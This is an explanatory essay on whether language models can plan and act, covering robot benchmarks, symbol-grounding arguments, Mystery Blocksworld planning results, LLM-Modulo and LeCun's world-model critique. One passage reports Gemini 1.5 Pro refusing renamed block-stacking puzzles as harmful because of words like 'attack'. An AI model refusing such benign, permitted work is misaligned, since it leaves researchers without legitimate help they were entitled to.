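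Removing tasks that GPT-6 Luna could solve from the core set probably also removed some that related models find easy, so Astra's lead might be larger on a neutral selection. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* (2026) points out that Astra's first place on RoboDojo also depended on the choice of tasks. The comparison between full access and sensors avoids much of this problem because both sides use the same tasks, but the gap could be larger or smaller on easier tasks.

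Newer models have already overtaken those in the exam. On Artificial Analysis's humanoid test, GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra 71.0. But grasping remained difficult. Laurente-Ticong reports that in every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers around it.

Another benchmark, Robots' Last Exam, tested nine models on 16 complete workflows in settings such as a café and a laboratory. According to the Vietnamese news report *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of them with grippers that could move freely through the air, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed one. When the models had to control a simulated robot's body and arms, none completed any. Fable did much better on short, separate tasks that began from a prepared scene, and completed 46 of 80. A prepared scene has some of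 the benefit of a saved state, because a mistake in one task can't ruin the next.

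## Arguments that more data would not be enough

Experiments like the Embodied First Exam can show that a model fails, but not that it always will. Some researchers and philosophers have therefore argued on theoretical grounds that there is a lasting limit. Their arguments concern what a model's words refer to, how it forms a plan, and whether predicting text can teach it what actions do.

### The argument from meaning

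Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. A person who already speaks another language might eventually decipher it, as scholars have done with ancient scripts, because they know a language and the world it describes. Someone trying to learn a first language this way could look up words forever without learning what any of them stands for.

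Harnad aimed this argument at symbolic AI, meaning programs that combine symbols according to explicit rules. Its first premise is that such a program handles symbols purely by their shape. Its second premise is that links between symbols can't show what any of them refers to. It follows that any meaning in the program's output comes from the people who read it, as with the words in a book.

Under this argument, only some words need their own link to the world. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) explains that a person who knows enough words by other means can learn the rest from definitions. For example, if a system can already pick out cups and handles, a sentence can teach it what a mug is. Harnad proposed connecting the basic words to sensory input through learned detectors for the features that distinguish, say, a horse from a donkey. He thought neural networks might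 learn those detectors.

Language models are neural networks, but a model trained only on text has no sensory input. It represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects the words around it. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) says this raises the same difficulty as the dictionary, with numbers in place of symbols.

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the best-known case against language models. In its story, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that is very good at finding patterns taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things the messages describe. After listening for a long time, it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself.

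Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. The octopus in their thought experiment has access only to the words, and they argue that no quantity of words could reveal the intent. A language model trained only on text is in the same position. They expected the octopus's lack of understanding to show eventually, for instance when a castaway asked about building a coconut catapult.

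This last claim is a prediction about behavior, and it now looks doubtful because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, language models often give plausible answers to questions of this kind. In their own version of the story, the castaways may never notice the switch, yet the octopus's messages still seem to have no meaning of their own. The argument therefore contains two claims, that a system trained on text will eventually make a mistake that exposes it, and that its words would refer to nothing even if it never made one. Tests of plans can provide evidence only about the first.

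### Replies to the octopus

Chalmers (2023), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, questions the assumption that a thinker needs senses. He considers a being without senses that can still reason, for instance about mathematics. If such a being is possible, a language model's lack of senses does not by itself show that it can't think. This argument doesn't show that any existing model thinks, and a being that reasons well about mathematics might still be unable to recognize a physical object such as a sponge.

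Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that words need a connection to the world, but deny that this requires a camera or a body. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding: a word's connection to the thing it refers to, to a sensory representation, to other words, to an interpretation shared by two speakers, or to an entry in a database. Only the connection to the thing itself answers Harnad's question. They argue that some language models, particularly those fine-tuned with human feedback, have this connection because of their causal history. To take an invented example, if raters mark down false answers about Paris, the city itself helps determine how the model uses the word "Paris".

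Some who argue that language models' words can refer to things in the world do not claim that the models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks them why reference would matter if it isn't evidence of understanding.

Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested part of the question in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*. They gave models trained only on text, including GPT-3, examples that paired words with simple nonverbal representations, such as red, green and blue values for colors and positions in a small grid for directions. They then tested the models on words missing from the examples, such as shades of blue after examples of red. The largest version of GPT-3 often gave the right word or a close one.

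GPT-3 might have memorized color codes from web pages, so the researchers also rotated the whole color space, which gave every color new numbers but preserved its relations to the others. The model still did much better than when they paired names and colors at random. It had evidently learned from text how colors relate to one another, and needed only a few examples to map those relations onto the new numbers. A critic can reply that the three numbers for each color are also text, so the model has only learned to match words with other symbols. Even so, the result counts against the view that a model trained on words learns nothing that could be connected to the world.

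### Adding cameras and arms

Bender and Koller's argument covers systems trained on the form of language alone, so it doesn't apply to a model that also learns from images or robot recordings. Harnad regarded sensory input as part of the solution. The philosopher John Searle, whose work inspired Harnad's dictionary example, didn't think it was enough. In his 1980 Chinese room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for answering Chinese questions and gives perfect answers without understanding them. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) recounts that when critics suggested adding cameras and microphones, Searle replied that these would supply "just more Chinese".

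*Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) applies the same reasoning to robots, arguing that the symbols a robot's computer receives from the camera and sends to the arm mean nothing to the computer. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a camera isn't enough, because linking a word to an image inside the system connects one internal representation to another and doesn't explain how either connects to the world.

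In Searle's version of the argument, the limit applies to RT-2 as much as to GPT-3, and no data of any kind would remove it. A limit that all these systems share can't explain why one plan works and another fails. In Yang and colleagues' study, a rule-based planner succeeded in all of the simulated homes and a language model often failed, although the symbols meant nothing to either system in Searle's sense.

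Like the elevator controller, a plan can work even if its words don't refer to anything in the philosophers' sense. The words must still lead reliably to the right objects, but the rest of the system can make that connection, as SayCan's trained policies did.

Harnad had heard a similar answer from defenders of symbolic AI, who said that a program only needed the right connection to the world. He replied that making this connection was almost the whole problem. His reply has held up well as a warning to engineers. Several robots in earlier experiments failed because their software missed an object or confused it with another. But better sensors and more varied recordings can reduce such errors, so these failures are not evidence that more data would fall short.

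### The argument from planning

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models don't plan. It says a planner must know which actions exist, what each requires and what each changes, and must also combine those actions so that no step spoils another. The paper grants that language models are a rich, if unreliable, source of knowledge about actions. But it argues that they combine actions by retrieving something that resembles plans they have seen, which works only when the steps barely interact or the training data contained a very similar case.

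They also argue that a language model can't be searching for an answer in any principled way, because it spends the same amount of computation on each token however hard the problem is. They add that models fail to check their own work. In an experiment with graph coloring, a puzzle in which connected points must have different colors, GPT-4 did worse when it criticized its own answers, because it sometimes failed to recognize a correct answer and moved on to a wrong one.

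If a model plans by retrieving plans it has seen, more written plans would give it more to retrieve but would not teach it to assemble a plan for a new situation.

### Three blocks and two vocabularies

Researchers often test this claim with blocks world, in which a hand stacks blocks on a table. The hand can hold one block at a time and can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose block C is on block A, and block B is on the table beside them. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

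| Step | Ordinary wording | Renamed wording | Why the step is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A | The hand is empty and nothing is on C |
| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C | The hand is holding C |
| 3 | Pick up B | Attack B | The hand is empty and nothing is on B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Overcome B from C | The hand is holding B and nothing is on C |
| 5 | Pick up A | Attack A | The hand is empty and nothing is on A |
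| 6 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B | The hand is holding A and nothing is on B |

After step 2, A is free, but B has to go on C before A goes on B, because B can't move with A on top of it. A careless planner might put A on B at once because the goal asks for A on B. Kambhampati and colleagues say models don't work through this kind of interaction between parts of a goal.

Mystery Blocksworld, a test described by Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, renames the terms used in block-stacking problems. For example, a block with nothing on it has "province", and an empty hand is "harmony". The prompt states every rule in this vocabulary, so the logic is unchanged, and a conventional planning program finds the same solution under either set of names. A model that depends on remembered text about stacking blocks can no longer use that text.

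### From GPT-4 to o1

Valmeekam and colleagues used 600 problems with three to five blocks. The table gives the number solved when the prompt contained no worked example.

| System | Ordinary names | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |
| Fast Downward, a conventional planner | 600 | 600 |

The near-zero scores in the right-hand column were strong evidence for the retrieval account. The evidence became stronger when GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems after the researchers gave it the full key for translating the strange words back into terms for blocks and hands.

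Words like "attack" and "pain" have negative associations, however. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the renamed problems as harmful, so the researchers could not score it. They avoided this in another version by using random strings of letters and digits.

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was an early version of a model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved more than half of the renamed problems and 224 of the 600 with random strings. But it solved only 23.6% of larger problems with ordinary names that needed at least 20 steps. When the researchers made the goal impossible, it correctly said so 27% of the time and wrote a full plan anyway 54% of the time.

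Valmeekam and colleagues responded by distinguishing ordinary language models, which they call approximate retrievers, from "large reasoning models" such as o1, which they accept may be approximate reasoners. With this distinction, the original claim can still hold for GPT-4, but they concede that a system built on a language model could overcome the limit.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new problems of eight types, including blocks-world problems with up to 477 blocks. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan. In the renamed version, random strings replaced all the names.

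| System | Ordinary names, of 360 | Random names, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

The planner Scorpion Maidu won one track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. It had 30 minutes per problem on a single processor core, while the language models ran on large clusters of graphics processors, so the comparison does not show which approach is more efficient. The comparison also covers only problems where any valid plan is acceptable. Corrêa and colleagues write that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan has to be the shortest possible.

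Recognizing the underlying problems doesn't seem to explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro's score held up with random names. Its written reasoning shows that it often identified four of the eight problem types, including blocks world, from their structure, but never identified the other four. With random names, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 on the types it recognized and from 141 to 134 on the rest.

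Little room for improvement remains on the older benchmark that includes Mystery Blocksworld. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, averaged 97% across four sets of problems, including Mystery Blocksworld.

Renaming still makes some models plan worse. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced the names in blocks-world problems a few at a time. The share of valid plans from the language model they tested fell from 67.5% with no names replaced to 40.0% with all of them replaced. The model never refused to answer, but more of its steps were malformed or impossible.

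A drop in performance after renaming shows that a model uses familiar names, but not that it relies on them alone. People would probably make more mistakes with the strange vocabulary too. Success after renaming is more informative, because remembered text about blocks can't easily explain it.

### What changed between the models

The premise about computation has also weakened. A model uses a fixed amount of computation per token, but a reasoning model can write more tokens when a problem is hard. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more tokens on the renamed problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. Kambhampati and colleagues had already argued that reasoning step by step changes the problem the model is solving. That change hardly matters to someone who wants a working plan, as long as the model writes the steps itself.

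Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's large gain probably came from training on problems that require reasoning. If so, Kambhampati and colleagues may have been right that more of the kind of text used to train GPT-4 would not have been enough, even though a different kind of training was. Because that training and the extra computation were introduced together, the scores can't show how much each contributed.

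*Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026) shows how much changing the prompt alone can improve a model's plans. Kumar and Cohen asked DeepSeek V3 to find a path between two rooms on a grid of 64 squares. The prompt included a map, but the model's paths often went through walls, and none was a valid route to the goal. Adding 20,000 characters of complete solutions to similar problems raised its success rate to 9%. The researchers then used a checking program to find the first bad move in each of 60 practice attempts and added short corrections to the prompt, such as which moves are possible from a given square. With only 2,000 characters of these corrections, the model succeeded 89% of the time.

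Kumar and Cohen suspect that models don't consistently use rules given in a prompt. This would also explain some of the failures in SIMMER, which suggested a fundamental limit after models broke rules stated in the prompt. But a failure is not fundamental if a few lines of corrective text can remove it without changing the model. The corrections depended on an outside program that contained the rules, which is close to what Kambhampati and colleagues recommend.

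### Checking the plan or translating the problem

In Kambhampati and colleagues' LLM-Modulo framework, a language model proposes a plan and separate programs, called critics, check it. One critic might check preconditions and another the budget. If a critic finds a fault, the system adds it to the prompt and the model tries again. Critics can reject bad plans, but the model still has to propose a good one. With up to 15 rounds, the success rate reached 82% on ordinary blocks world but only about 10% on the renamed version.

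If every proposal had an independent 35% chance of being right, roughly GPT-4's rate for single attempts, 15 proposals would solve 99.8% of the problems. The shortfall suggests that the model kept making related mistakes, like the household planners that retried the same failed approach. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) recommends putting reasoning models such as o1 in the same loop, where they would make better but still fallible proposals.

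In LLM+P, a method from 2023, the language model only translates a request into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and a conventional planner finds the steps. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *DUPLEX*, explain that the translation is fragile because a single missing fact or invented object can ruin it, and LLM+P has no way to recover. In their system, the model only fills in a form that lists the objects, their present state and the goal, and a script turns the form into PDDL. If the planner finds no solution, a larger model reads the error report and repairs the PDDL file.

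Both approaches can make up for weak planning, but they can't correct a wrong description of the scene. They guarantee only that a plan is valid according to the description the software has. Suppose the milk is in a closed fridge but the description lists the fridge as open. The planner would produce a plan with no step for opening it, and the plan would pass every check. DUPLEX wouldn't attempt a repair, because the planner would have found a solution.

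The need for a conventional planner depends on the language model. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, a system that combined GPT-5.4 with such a planner solved every problem in three of the four sets, far more than GPT-5.4 alone. The same system made almost no difference when it used Gemini 3 Flash.

### The argument from prediction

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers this kind of planning the easy part because someone has already written down what each action does. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argues that an agent has to predict the results of its possible actions to act well in an unfamiliar situation. It needs a world model to do this, which is a learned version of the transition function M(s, a), which gives the next state. Training on text rewards a model for predicting words, and text leaves out most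 of what happens when a cup tips over, for example. More text would therefore improve the model's word predictions but teach it little about how physical objects behave.

LeCun wants machines to learn mainly from video, by predicting an abstract summary of what happens next instead of every pixel. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company based on this approach.

His argument also applies in part to vision-language-action models. A model like RT-2 learns which movement people made after a given image, but its training doesn't require it to predict what the movement will do. Kambhampati and colleagues similarly question whether a system that can complete sentences would get any better at planning by learning to complete dance moves.

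The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reports that some researchers blame next-word training for weaknesses in basic skills such as working memory. Others point out that people develop these skills by acting in the world, while language models learn passively from text. Both explanations are plausible, but a list of failures can't show that either is correct.

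LeCun's former group at Meta has offered more direct evidence. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model chose movements by predicting their results and comparing those with a picture of the goal. It controlled robot arms that picked up and placed objects in two laboratories that weren't in its training data. This shows that a world model learned mostly from video can guide a robot, but not that such a model is necessary. GPT-6 Astra also did well at simple picking and placing in simulation.

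One reply to LeCun is that predicting a sequence well can require a model of whatever produced it. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small network that developed a simple world model through next-token training. Researchers trained it to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board. They could still read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, its predictions changed to match.

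Othello is a favorable case because the moves completely determine the board, whereas a recipe doesn't determine where a dropped egg will roll. The reply therefore works best where text contains the relevant facts. LeCun's argument is strongest for details that text leaves out, such as friction or the exact moment a part slips. Astra's results in the Embodied First Exam are consistent with this, since having exact positions helped it little with precise work. But they could also be due to too little training data on such work. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could train one model to imitate the movements in a set of robot recordings and another to predict the results of those movements, then compare the two on new tasks.

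In talks from 2023, LeCun also argued that errors must accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as *n* grows. Corrêa and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with a constant error rate unless that rate is very small. GPT-5 wrote one valid plan with 1,729 steps, and it would need an error rate below 0.04% per step to have even a 50% chance of doing that. This plan was the longest of its successes and came from a type of problem with repetitive steps. The formula also ignores a model's ability to detect and correct a mistake before it gives its answer.

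### Writing a plan and carrying it out

In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus distinguishes a language model from the goal-pursuing agents that appear in its text. A model trained to predict text learns to continue whatever it receives, much as a physics simulation can run from any starting state. If someone with a goal wrote the text so far, a good continuation will serve that goal. A system that writes a sensible plan can therefore look like an agent, but the goal belongs to the simulated author, and the same model can continue another text as an author who wants the opposite.

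GPT-3's plan for making popcorn failed as a set of commands, but it may have been a reasonable prediction of what a person would write, since people who explain how to make popcorn rarely mention picking up the bag. A poor plan is also weak evidence of the best a model can do, because a model that predicts text can imitate a careless author as well as a careful one.

A good plan is weak evidence that the system can carry it out. Kambhampati and colleagues think much of the enthusiasm for AI agents comes from confusing acting with planning. They write that a language model can easily call a tool, but that this doesn't guarantee a series of calls will achieve anything.

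In SayCan, the language model received no report that a grasp had failed, so it kept planning as if the robot were holding a sponge. Inner Monologue reduced this problem by adding the outcome of each step to the model's prompt. Carrying out a plan therefore depends on the whole system, including its cameras, its controls and the software that reports each result.

*Simulators* describes models trained to predict text, so its account fits GPT-3 better than it fits Astra. OpenAI also trained Astra by reinforcement learning, which rewards results. This training could make pursuing a goal a more stable feature of the model itself, but completing a task on request doesn't show that this has happened, and neither would settling what the model's words refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière think internal states connected to the world may be an important step toward agency, but are probably not enough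 for it.
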